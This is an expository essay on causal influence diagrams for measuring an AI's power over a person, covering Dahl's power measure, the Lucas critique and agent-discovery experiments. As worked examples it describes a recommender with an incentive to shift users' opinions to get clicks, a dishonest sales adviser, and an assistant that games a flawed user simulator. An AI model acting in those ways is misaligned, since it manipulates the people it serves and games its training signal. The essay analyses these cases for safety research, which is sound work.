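# Modelling the influenced person as a decision-maker in causal models of AI power

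## Power over a person, and the diagrams used to model it

A causal model of AI power is a diagram, with probabilities attached, that modellers use to calculate how much an AI system changes what a person does. The AI might be a shopping assistant, a news feed or a program that sets insurance premiums. The diagram shows what the AI observes, what it can do and how its actions reach the person. Modellers can treat the person as one more variable, with a fixed probability of each response to each of the AI's actions. They can also treat the person as a second decision-maker, who chooses a response based on information and goals. This second approach takes its idea of power from political science and its tools from causal inference, which studies how to reason about causes and effects with probabilities, and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

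### Dahl's definition

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that one person, A, has power over another, B, insofar as A can make B act in a way that B would not otherwise do. Before giving this definition, he compared two commands to drivers. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but anyone would think him mad if he claimed to have caused it. He then imagines a policeman at an intersection where most traffic usually goes straight ahead. The policeman orders everyone to turn, and they do. The drivers do as they are told in both cases, but only the policeman's order changes what they do.

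Dahl measured A's power over B as M = p1 − p2, where p1 is the probability that B does a certain thing if A takes a certain action, and p2 is the probability that B does it if A does not. In his example, a student named Jones has a 0.01 chance of reading a particular book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at 0.01, M is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 0.99, M is 0.98. M is negative when A's action makes B less likely to do the thing, as with a son who reliably goes swimming when his father asks him to mow the lawn. The measure doesn't depend on A's intentions, which makes it easier to apply when A is an AI, although Dahl himself considered only relations among people.

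He also thought that saying only that A has power over B was nearly worthless. A useful statement should include the resources A draws on, how A uses them (often through threats or promises), the range of B's actions that A can affect, and how much power A has over B.

The formula does not require B to be a person, so one could compute M for a button and an automatic door. But Dahl's examples, and his words "would not otherwise do", presuppose a B who chooses and could have chosen differently. The threat works on Jones because he wants to pass the course, believes that Dahl will carry out the threat, and is free to read the book or leave it. If Jones had already decided to drop the course, the same threat would do little. The probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 result from Jones's choice in two sets of circumstances, so someone who knows only those two numbers cannot work out what he would do in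 a third.

### Causal graphs and three kinds of question

Dahl avoided the question of whether power is a kind of causation, but it caused a problem when he applied his measure. He and two colleagues had ranked 34 US senators by influence, treating each senator's recorded vote as a sign of what the senator had worked for beforehand. Dahl saw that this method would fail for a "chameleon", a senator who takes no position, guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it. If the chameleon always guesses correctly, the Senate passes every bill he votes for and rejects every bill he votes against, so he gets the maximum score of 1 without having influenced anybody.

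Causal graphs give an exact way to describe what went wrong. A causal graph is a set of variables, drawn as nodes, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use a standard example: a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm can prompt a call from the security company. For each node the modeller supplies probabilities conditional on its direct causes, such as the chance of the alarm sounding when there is a burglar and no earthquake. A node of this sort is a chance node. Multiplying the tables together gives the probability of any complete course of events:

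P(burglar, earthquake, alarm, call) = P(burglar) × P(earthquake) × P(alarm | burglar, earthquake) × P(call | alarm)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts the questions we can ask using such a model into three levels. The examples below follow *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), and the last column follows *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023).

| Kind of question | Example | What the modeller needs |
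|---|---|---|
| Prediction ("seeing") | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? | The joint probabilities of the variables (a Bayesian network) |
| Intervention ("doing") | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | The same, with arrows that run from cause to effect (a causal Bayesian network) |
| Counterfactual ("imagining") | I took aspirin and the headache went. Would it have gone anyway? | An exact rule for each variable, given its causes and some unobserved background factors (a structural causal model) |

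An intervention sets a variable from outside. The modeller deletes the arrows into that variable, gives it the chosen value and leaves every other table unchanged. Pearl writes the resulting probability of y as P(y | do(x)), to distinguish it from P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x occurs. If the chameleon is observed voting yes, the bill is certain to pass, but forcing him to vote yes cuts the arrow from his guess to his vote and doesn't change the bill's chance of passing, unless his vote is decisive. If p1 and p2 are probabilities under intervention, his M is correctly zero.

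Counterfactuals require more, as another of Dahl's examples shows. The Senate will raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for it on television and with probability 0.1 if he does not. The President makes his appeal, the Senate raises taxes, and we want to know whether it would have done so without the appeal. A structural causal model puts all the chance into background factors, here the mood of the Senate, so that the mood and the President's choice together determine the outcome. Suppose that with probability 0.1 the Senate is in a mood to raise taxes regardless, with probability 0.3 it will do so only after an appeal, and with probability 0.6 it will refuse either way. These figures reproduce Dahl's 0.4 and 0.1.

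The calculation then has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Use what happened to update the background. An appeal followed by a tax rise rules out the refusing mood, which leaves "regardless" with probability 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and "only after an appeal" with 0.75.
2. Change the variable in question, by taking the appeal away.
3. Read off the result. The Senate raises taxes with probability 0.25, so there is a 75% chance that the appeal made the difference.

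A more contrary Senate has a 0.4 probability of raising taxes only if there is an appeal, a 0.1 probability of raising them only if there is no appeal, and a 0.5 probability of not raising them either way. The probabilities of a tax rise with and without an appeal are again Dahl's 0.4 and 0.1, but this time, if taxes rise after an appeal, the appeal certainly made the difference. Experiments that switch the appeal on and off could not distinguish the two Senates, however often they were repeated. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the general rule that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Dahl's definition concerns interventions if it describes A's general ability to shift the odds, but it is a counterfactual if it describes what B would have done on a particular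 occasion.

### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram can represent decisions, which the burglar graph does not include, by adding two more types of node. A decision node is a variable whose value an agent chooses, and the arrows into it show what the agent knows when choosing. A utility node holds a number that measures how good the outcome is by the agent's own standards.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a machine learning system that recommends a daily calorie intake. The recommendation is the decision node and the user's fitness is the utility node. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot observe. It receives only a step count from a fitness tracker. Physical activity and step count are chance nodes.

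The modeller fills in tables for the chance and utility nodes and leaves the decision node blank. The agent fills the blank with a decision rule, also called a policy: the probability of each action for each thing the agent might observe. Any decision rule turns the diagram into an ordinary probability model, from which the modeller can compute the agent's expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. A rational agent, in the usual sense, adopts a decision rule with the highest expected utility. The modeller can therefore work out the agent's behaviour instead of entering response probabilities by hand. If the step counter becomes less reliable, or the definition of fitness changes, the best decision rule may change too.

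Everitt and colleagues connect this with a distinction made by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A causal graph can represent the "physical stance", which explains a thing by its mechanism, and an influence diagram can represent the "intentional stance", which explains it by its goals.

### Two decision-makers

A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, gives each of several agents their own decision and utility nodes. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, introduce it with an example in which Alice wants to build a patio with an ocean view, but her neighbour Bob's tree is in the way. She can poison the tree. Bob cannot see whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor, who makes it less likely that the tree will die. Alice cannot find her best decision rule without knowing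 Bob's, because the value of poisoning the tree depends on how likely he is to call the doctor. Bob does not need to know Alice's rule, because once he can see the state of the tree, how it got that way does not affect what he should do.

Often each agent's best choice depends on the other's. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) gives an example in which one side has threatened to retaliate if attacked. The threat may be sincere or a bluff, and the adversary must decide whether to attack without knowing which. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the side that made the threat, and the second is the adversary's.

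| | Adversary attacks | Adversary holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat is sincere** | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
| **Threat is a bluff** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the threatening side believes there is a 1% chance of an attack. A sincere threat then has an expected utility of 0.01 × (−1000) + 0.99 × 1 = −9.01, and a bluff has 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 0 = −0.01. Bluffing is the best response, meaning the choice with the highest expected utility given what the other side does. If the chance of an attack falls below 0.1%, a sincere threat becomes the best response.

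A Nash equilibrium is a set of decision rules in which no agent gains by changing its own rule alone. Vonk and colleagues find two equilibria here without randomising: a sincere threat with no attack, and a bluff with an attack. In a third, each side takes its dangerous option with probability 1/1000. An equilibrium need not be good or likely. The table also does not show which of the three will occur, which matters for power because "what the adversary would otherwise do" may differ between them.

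Still, unlike Dahl's figures for Jones, the table lets the modeller derive the adversary's responses from the payoffs instead of writing those responses into the model. An adversary who knows that the threat is sincere holds back, and one who knows that it is a bluff attacks. If the payoffs were different, the modeller could work out the responses again.

### Where the diagrams come from

Ronald Howard and James Matheson devised influence diagrams in the 1970s to help decision analysts and their clients lay out hard choices. Their own *Influence Diagram Retrospective* dates the invention to the middle of the decade, while Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, dates the introduction to the late 1970s. Their founding paper circulated as a technical report in 1981 and appeared in a journal only in 2005. The journal version of the paper on multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), Koller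 and Milch (2003), appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior*. Koller and Milch wanted faster computation, since a MAID can be exponentially smaller than the game tree for the same situation.

From 2019, Everitt and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, used influence diagrams with causal arrows to predict what a system trained on some objective would do. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with the diagrams' earlier use, which was to help people make better decisions. In 2023, Hammond and colleagues combined these lines of work in causal games, which are multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) with causal arrows. The most detailed version, the structural causal game, can also answer counterfactual questions.

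Accounts differ on how causal Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) already were in 2003. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Koller and Milch with the first synthesis of Pearl's causation and game theory. Hammond and colleagues place MAIDs between the first and second levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy, because the arrows among chance nodes need not be causal. Their reading seems more careful. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use causal games to ask when a group of agents behaves like a single agent.

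### The question for a model of power

Most of these tools were built for other purposes, which affects how they represent the person being influenced. One of the main examples in *Agent Incentives* is a system that picks posts for a user to get clicks. The posts are the decision node, the clicks are the utility node, and the user's opinion is a chance node between them. Such a diagram can show that the system has a reason to change the user's opinion. But it gives the user no decision node or goals, so the user can respond to a change in the system's policy only in ways the modeller has already specified.

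Adding a decision node is not enough by itself to model the influenced person as a decision-maker. Koller and Milch point out that a decision rule has exactly the same form as a chance node's probability table, so fixing the rule turns a decision node into a chance node. Two models can therefore predict the same present behaviour but differ in what they predict the person would do if the AI behaved differently.

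Any measure of power has to give sensible results in the easy cases. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which models an AI that can act only by sending messages to a human, requires the AI's power to be zero when its messages have no causal effect. When the human always complies, the AI's power must equal what it would have by acting directly. The paper also requires the measure to track the AI's ability to change outcomes, regardless of how good or bad they already are. Most real cases lie between no effect and full compliance: the person considers what the AI does and may or may not go along with it. What must a model contain for "the AI has power over this person" to have a computable meaning?

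## What is lost when the person is a chance node

A diagram in which only the AI has a decision node can show that the AI has a reason to influence someone, but it is less reliable for calculating how far the influence would succeed.

### The recommendation diagram

The designers of the post-picking system in *Agent Incentives* want clicks, but they do not want it to show polarising posts that make the user click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues draw the situation with five nodes:

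- the user's original opinions (a chance node)
- a model of those opinions, which the system observes (a chance node)
- the posts to show (the system's decision node)
- the user's opinions after seeing the posts (a chance node)
- clicks (the system's utility node)

A fixed function turns the posts, the user's opinions and some background randomness into clicks.

The diagram helps to detect what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. A system has this incentive on a variable X if influencing X is one of the ways it gains utility. Let d be some alternative decision, and let X_d be the value X would have taken under d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy π* and some situation the system might observe,

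E_π*[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E_π*[U]

Both averages are conditional on what the system observes. The left-hand side keeps the system's actual decision in every respect except its effect on X.

Suppose a provocative post stirs the user up and then gets a click with probability 0.8. A calm post leaves the user calm and gets a click with probability 0.6, so the system shows the provocative one. Suppose also that the chance of a click would drop to 0.5 if the user saw the provocative post but held the opinions they would have had after the calm one. The system then has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. The change of opinion is also the only reason to prefer the provocative post, since without it that post would be less likely to get a click than the calm one.

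The modeller can often check for this incentive without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. The path from posts to influenced opinions to clicks meets this condition. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. This removes the path, although the diagram alone does not specify how the designers obtain that prediction. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, instead rewards the system for the clicks the user would give after seeing posts that leave opinions unchanged.

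An instrumental control incentive concerns the system's goals, not its power over the user. The path criterion shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. Carey also points out that a recommender can change opinions as a side effect, for instance if the most persuasive videos happen to be the ones the user already wanted to click. To calculate the system's power, a modeller needs the probabilities in the user's tables, which usually come from past behaviour.

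Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model of users on records of past recommenders, then use it to predict how preferences would shift under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet. With simulated users, the predictions were almost as good as those made with the true rules of preference change. Carroll and colleagues note that the model must also make predictions from histories that were not in its training data, and they hope that data from many different recommenders will help.

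### The adviser example

A simpler case shows what can go wrong. A product is good with probability 0.3. An AI adviser knows whether it is good and tells a person either "buy" or "don't". The person gets +1 for buying a good product, −1 for buying a bad one, and 0 for not buying.

The first adviser is honest and says "buy" only when the product is good. Following its advice earns the person 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 on average, which is better than never buying (0) or always buying (−0.4). The person therefore follows it, and the records show a purchase after every "buy" and none after any "don't". A modeller who fits a chance node to these records gets:

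P(purchase | "buy") = 1 and P(purchase | "don't") = 0

The company then replaces the honest adviser with an AI that earns a commission on each sale and always says "buy". Under the fitted chance node, the AI makes a sale with probability 1.

Now suppose the person knows the new AI's policy. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the product is good after the AI says "buy" is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3

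This is what the person believed before the AI said anything, so the word carries no information. Buying has an expected value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the person never buys and the probability of a sale is 0.

The person would not buy without an adviser either. On Dahl's measure, the AI's power to produce a sale is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 if the modeller treats the person as the fitted chance node and 0 − 0 = 0 if the modeller treats them as a decision-maker. Both models give the same predictions for the honest adviser, so no amount of data from that period could show which one to use.

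### The Lucas critique

The fitted probability of 1 depends on the adviser's honesty as well as on the person. The person bought on hearing "buy" because that adviser used the word only for good products. When the company changes the adviser, the person loses this reason to buy, but the probability in the chance node stays at 1.

Economists had the same problem with their forecasting models. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that the equations in these models come from the decision rules of consumers and firms. The best decision rule depends on what people expect, and a new government policy changes what they should expect. An equation that fits well under the old policy may therefore fail under the new one. Economists now call this argument the Lucas critique, though Lucas said earlier economists, including Knight and Muth, had already implied most of it.

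One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that invest in equipment. Earlier estimates of its effect assumed that firms would treat the credit as permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to end soon has an extra reason to invest while it lasts. Using a 14% cost of capital and 15% annual depreciation, Lucas calculated what happens when the credit switches on in an economy where firms already know its usual pattern. If the credit comes often but never lasts, the switch raises the capital firms want by about seven times as much as it would if the credit came very rarely but then stayed for good. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. The credit is the same size in each case, just as the two advisers use the same word, but the response depends on the policy behind it.

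*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) applies the argument to machine-learned models of an economy. A model trained under a single policy cannot recover how people would behave under a different one, however much data it gets. A structural model includes people's preferences and the available technology, so the modeller can solve again for their behaviour under the new policy.

Economists disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) reports that Rudebusch found only modest effects in models of monetary policy, while Lindé argued that a standard test could not detect the problem in small samples. Estrella and Fuhrer found that some models with forward-looking people were less stable than backward-looking models that fitted the data better. Adding goals and expectations to a model does not guarantee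 better forecasts, because the modeller can get the goals and expectations wrong too. The adviser example is an extreme case because the new policy removes all the information from the message and the person knows it.

AI developers face a version of this problem when they train assistants on simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that a simulator trained on past conversations may give unrealistic replies when the assistant changes and takes the conversation somewhere new. The assistant can then learn to exploit the simulator's errors. A sales AI trained against the fitted chance node above would learn to say "buy" every time and get a perfect score, but it would sell nothing to a person who knew its policy.

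A modeller could try to repair the chance node by adding an arrow from the AI's policy to the person's response, with separate probabilities for each policy. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) makes a similar proposal for simulated users, training the simulator with the assistant's policy as an input. The repaired node would give the right answers if its probabilities were right, but the modeller would have to find them for every policy of interest, including policies nobody has tried. A decision node lets the modeller derive them all from the 0.3 chance of a good product, the payoffs and an assumption about how the person chooses. *ADAGE* (2025) takes a related approach to simulations of whole economies or markets, in which agents learn new rules of behaviour when their environment changes.

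### Goals, reasons and unused options

The fitted chance node records only how often the person bought after each message. It omits what the person wants, why they followed the advice and what else they could have done. Two changes to the example show why this matters. In one, a partial refund reduces the loss on a bad product from 1 to 0.2. In the other, there is no refund, but the person can pay 0.1 for an independent test that reveals the product's quality. The table gives the probability of a sale in each case.

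| Situation | Fitted chance node | Person who knows the situation and decides | The same person with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest AI | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| AI says "buy" for all good products and one bad product in ten | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |
| AI always says "buy" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI always says "buy", with a partial refund | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI always says "buy", with an independent test | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

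With the refund, buying has an expected value of 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the person buys. The chance node predicts the sale correctly, but a modeller who relied on it would credit the sale to the AI's message, even though the person would have bought without hearing it. To see this, the modeller needs to know what the person stands to gain and lose.

The person can test the product and buy it only if it is good, which is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 on average. Nobody paid for a test while the honest adviser was giving the same information for free, so the old records don't show this option. But the option still determines what the person would do without the AI, which is one side of Dahl's comparison.

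The records also leave out the person's reasons. Someone who obeys the adviser without thinking would have produced the same data as someone who follows it because it is honest. Only the second person would stop buying from the sales-driven AI.

### When a chance node is enough

In the table, both models give 0.37 for the AI that occasionally recommends a bad product. When that AI recommends buying, the product is good with probability 0.3/0.37, or about 0.81, so following the advice is still the best choice. A chance node gives the right answer if the change in the AI doesn't change the person's decision rule. But the modeller usually needs some idea of the person's goals to know this in advance.

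A chance node can represent reflexes well, and firm habits too for as long as they last. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) write in *Discovering Agents* that people can be almost perfect agents in some contexts and "manipulable like tools in others". They contrast agents with a thermostat, which would keep operating the heater in the old way even if somebody altered the heater to cool the room. A person who flinches at a loud alert, or who accepts every pop-up out of habit, may be just as unresponsive to a change in what the action leads to.

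A chance node can also work when people do not notice the change. If the company switches advisers secretly, the person keeps trusting the word "buy", and the predicted sale probability of 1 is correct at first. This is a post-policy intervention, a change made after the person has settled on a decision rule. But if the person discovers each product's quality after buying it, they can tell that something has changed after a single bad purchase, because the honest adviser never caused one. The chance that three purchases from the new AI are all good is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

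Small changes can go unnoticed for longer. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Leeper and Zha that fitted relationships remain usable when a policy change is so modest that the public would take a long time to learn of it. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) adds that a brief, temporary change gives people less scope to revise their decision rules. Whether the fitted relationships hold depends on whether people treat the change as a disturbance within the existing policy or as a new policy.

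Short horizons help for a similar reason. Lucas accepted that economic models often forecast well over short periods, because people usually adapt slowly, but he warned against trusting the models for choosing policies on that basis. People may change their spending immediately if the government announces a temporary tax surcharge, and slow reactions are still effects of the policy. He also saw no reason to expect fitted equations to be accurate when a policy deliberately fools people, which is a serious limitation for anyone modelling a manipulative AI.

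Developers can limit the error by simulating only a few turns at a time from a real conversation, and then retraining the simulator on new data. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* recommends both precautions, but notes that short simulations limit how far ahead the assistant can learn to plan.

A chance node may be enough if the modeller only wants to rule out an instrumental control incentive. Carey proves that when several decisions in a diagram serve the same utility, the modeller can replace all but one of them with chance nodes. He shows that if the path criterion then finds no incentive at the remaining decision, no choice of policies for the others can create one.

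This does not carry over to agents with different goals. In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of a learning system in which a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The actor's utility is that prediction, so no path from its action to its utility goes through the state of the world. But the critic learns which actions lead to rewarding states, so the actor ends up behaving as if it wanted to control those states.

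Kenton and colleagues conclude that single-agent incentive analysis can be trusted only if the rules governing the non-decision nodes stay the same when the rules governing other nodes change. The person in the adviser example breaks this condition, because they respond differently to "buy" when they learn that the AI has a new policy.

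## Testing whether the person acts as an agent

Experiments can partly settle whether to draw someone as a chance node or a decision node. Kenton and colleagues count something as an agent, roughly, if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

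Records of what a system has done are not enough to apply this definition. Kenton and colleagues compare it with an earlier one by Orseau and colleagues, under which a system is an agent if an objective gives a much shorter description of its behaviour. The rock can wrongly qualify as an agent under that criterion. The criterion also works badly for a system with only two possible actions, because its behaviour already has a very short description. Both problems arise with the purchase records from the honest adviser, since the person can only buy or not buy and the records do not show why they bought.

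### Mechanism variables

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets 1 for finding it and 0 otherwise. The influence diagram is choice → position → cheese.

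Choosing right gives the mouse an average reward of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gives it 0.3. These averages swap if the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9, or if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way with probability 0.75. A mouse that knows about either change should choose left.

The modeller represents such changes by adding a mechanism variable for each node, which stands for the rule that produces the node's value from its direct causes. The mechanism variable for position is the slip probability, the one for cheese is the cheese's location odds, and the one for choice is the mouse's decision rule. The resulting mechanised graph has extra arrows that show which mechanisms respond to which others. Here, arrows run from both the slip probability and the location odds to the decision rule.

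These arrows run opposite to the ordinary ones. The mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese, and the odds of finding cheese affect how it chooses. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues call this "backwards causality" in *Agency from a causal perspective*. Their example is a man who runs his sprinkler because it makes the grass green, and who might water less if his grass needed less water.

Changing a mechanism variable is a pre-policy intervention, and changing an ordinary variable is a post-policy one. Suppose an experimenter puts the mouse on the ice many times. If the experimenter alters the ice in every run, the mouse can learn about the change and adjust its decision rule. If the experimenter instead pushes the mouse to the left in a single run after it has finished learning, it can't adjust that rule.

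### From experiments to a diagram

The experimenter looks for arrows one pair of variables at a time. Let W and V be the pair and Y all the other variables, including the mechanisms. The experimenter fixes Y at some values y, sets W first to w and then to w′, and draws an arrow from W to V if

P(V | do(Y = y, W = w)) ≠ P(V | do(Y = y, W = w′))

for at least one choice of y, w and w′. Fixing everything else excludes effects that reach V through a third variable.

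The arrows alone do not show what the mouse wants, since it responds to the ice as well as to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore pick out some of the arrows between mechanisms as "terminal". To find them, the experimenter cuts a variable off from its effects, by making the variables directly downstream ignore their causes, and makes sure that any agent knows. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests:

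- V's mechanism still responds after the experimenter cuts W off from its effects. This indicates that W matters for its own sake.
- V's mechanism stops responding after the experimenter cuts V off from its effects. This indicates that V was responding because of what it could bring about.

The arrow from the cheese odds to the mouse's decision rule passes both tests. The cheese node has no effects in the diagram, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse would stop caring where the cheese is if its choice no longer affected its position. The arrow from the slip probability fails because the mouse would ignore changes in the ice if its position didn't affect whether it got the cheese.

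The experimenter can now read off the influence diagram. A node is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other nodes are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through a chain.

Kenton and colleagues also give a procedure for the opposite direction, working out the mechanism arrows from an influence diagram. A modeller who has already drawn a game can use it to predict what experiments should find. In Koller and Milch's tree-poisoning game, for example, there should be an arrow from Bob's decision rule to Alice's, because she needs to know how likely he is to call the tree doctor, but not from hers to his.

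### The assumptions, and how people break them

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

1. Different agents' decisions and utilities form separate groups. To find the groups, link each decision to every utility of the same agent that it can affect without going through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected group must belong to one agent and contain at least one decision and one utility.
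2. Every agent plays optimally in every situation the experimenter creates.
3. An agent with several equally good decision rules always picks the same one.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter.
5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic rule, in a way that the agents know about.

Real people often violate the second assumption. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, then saw an artificial agent's judgement and its confidence. They worked with seven agents that behaved differently, and they adapted their use of the advice, but not optimally.

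The procedure can find a decision even if the agent does not act optimally, as long as the diagram includes something the agent cares about enough and the experimenter can make changes that alter the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. Under these weaker conditions, it may also mislabel some nodes as decisions. MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree, which experimenters could measure by how fast an agent adapts, how well, and to how many kinds of change.

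People also break ties inconsistently. If the mouse slips half the time, left and right are equally good. A person might then switch for no particular reason, and the experimenter could mistake the switch for a response to whatever had just changed.

Awareness is the hardest assumption to satisfy, and psychologists have encountered the same problem in research on habits. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, describe two standard tests. Outcome devaluation makes the reward for an action less desirable, which resembles a change to the utility's mechanism. Contingency degradation reverses the link between action and reward, so that acting prevents the reward. This resembles a change to the mechanism between choice and outcome. Behaviour that persists through both tests is a habit. Animals can develop habits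 after long training, but researchers have struggled to induce them in people in the laboratory.

A person who fails the test may still be pursuing a goal. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, conclude that experimenters wrongly classify goal-directed actions as habits when the devaluation is deficient. Someone who still wants the reward has no reason to stop working for it. Being able to say which action leads to which outcome also seems to matter. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, each additional standard deviation of this knowledge went with about 2.4 times the odds of being classified as goal-directed. The direction of causation is unclear, since people who pursue goals may also pay more attention to outcomes.

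People vary widely even on a single task. The experiment in *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain and goal-directed behavior during outcome devaluation* measured how often participants kept making an old response after its outcome had lost its value. The average was about 10% of trials, compared with a 7% error rate when the outcome was still valuable. Individuals ranged from 0 to 64%, so an average would hide the few people who hardly adapted.

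The first assumption fails in some situations that matter for AI. One is the assistance game, in which a robot helps a human who has the same utility, but doesn't observe the human's preferences directly. The procedure assigns all the decisions in this game to a single agent. It would do the same with an AI adviser whose reward was exactly the person's payoff, so a modeller who wants to measure that adviser's power has to distinguish the adviser from the person in some other way.

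The procedure also misses agents whose actions affect their own utility only through other people's policies. Kenton and colleagues give a game in which the first agent's action affects only the second agent's payoff, and the second agent's action affects the first agent's payoff. The procedure labels the first agent's decision and utility as chance nodes. An AI that punishes people after they have acted could be such a case. The punishment comes too late to change what they did, but people who expect it may behave differently.

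### A recommender that optimises a model of its users

A modeller might want a mechanised graph even after drawing an influence diagram. For example, Everitt and colleagues concluded that the recommendation system rewarded for predicted clicks has no incentive to control its users' opinions, but whether that holds depends on how the designers obtain the user model that predicts the clicks.

Kenton and colleagues point out that designers commonly fit such a model to data on past users. In the earlier example, the fitted model predicts a click probability of 0.8 for a provocative post and 0.6 for a calm one, so the system shows the provocative post. If provocative posts did not change people's opinions, past users would have clicked on them with a probability of only 0.5. The model fitted to that data would have predicted 0.5, and the system would have shown the calm post.

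The system's policy depends on how posts influence people. In the mechanised graph, an arrow runs from the mechanism of the influenced opinions to the mechanism of the predicted clicks, and another runs from the mechanism of the predicted clicks to the system's decision rule. By the adaptation criterion, the system is influencing its users' opinions in a goal-directed way, although its reward never includes a real click. The click-prediction model is not a second agent, because it would fit the data in the same way even if nothing depended on its predictions, so the arrow into the predicted clicks is not terminal.

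Everitt and colleagues probably meant a prediction made by a different procedure that would not depend on how posts change opinions. In that case the arrow is absent and their conclusion holds. The influence diagram is the same in both cases. A developer could check which case applies by refitting the model to simulated users whose opinions never change and seeing whether the recommendations change.

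### Actor and critic

Suppose one action in the actor-critic system from the previous section leads to a reward of 1 and the other to 0. The critic learns to predict these rewards, and the actor picks the better action. If an experimenter swaps the rewards but freezes the critic's predictions, the actor keeps choosing the same action. If the critic can relearn, its predictions swap and the actor switches to the other action. So the state of the world affects the actor's decision rule only through the critic's.

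A modeller could easily draw the critic as the only agent, with accurate predictions as its utility and the actor as a chance node that follows instructions. Neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility, so the diagram implies that the system is not trying to influence either, when in practice it is trying to influence both. The researcher Paul Christiano raised this case with Kenton and colleagues in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis.

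The discovery procedure avoids the error by finding two separate groups of terminal arrows, one connecting the actor's action to the predicted reward and the other connecting the critic's predictions to their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the single-agent test for incentives does not apply here and that a multi-agent version would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic.

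A diagram with one agent can still be accurate if it leaves out the critic and shows action → state → reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in the one-step case, this simpler model agrees with the detailed one under every matching intervention. Leaving out the critic works because the simpler model's agent still adapts to changes in the state, as the whole system does. Drawing the actor as a fixed chance node fails, as it does for the person in the adviser example, because it removes a response that matters.

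The influenced party may also be a group, such as a household or a committee. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with predicting no change, this reduced the error by 95% under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting and by 89% when the median vote decided, but increased it by 9% when a randomly chosen citizen decided. Whether an AI faces one agent or many can therefore depend on how the group makes decisions.

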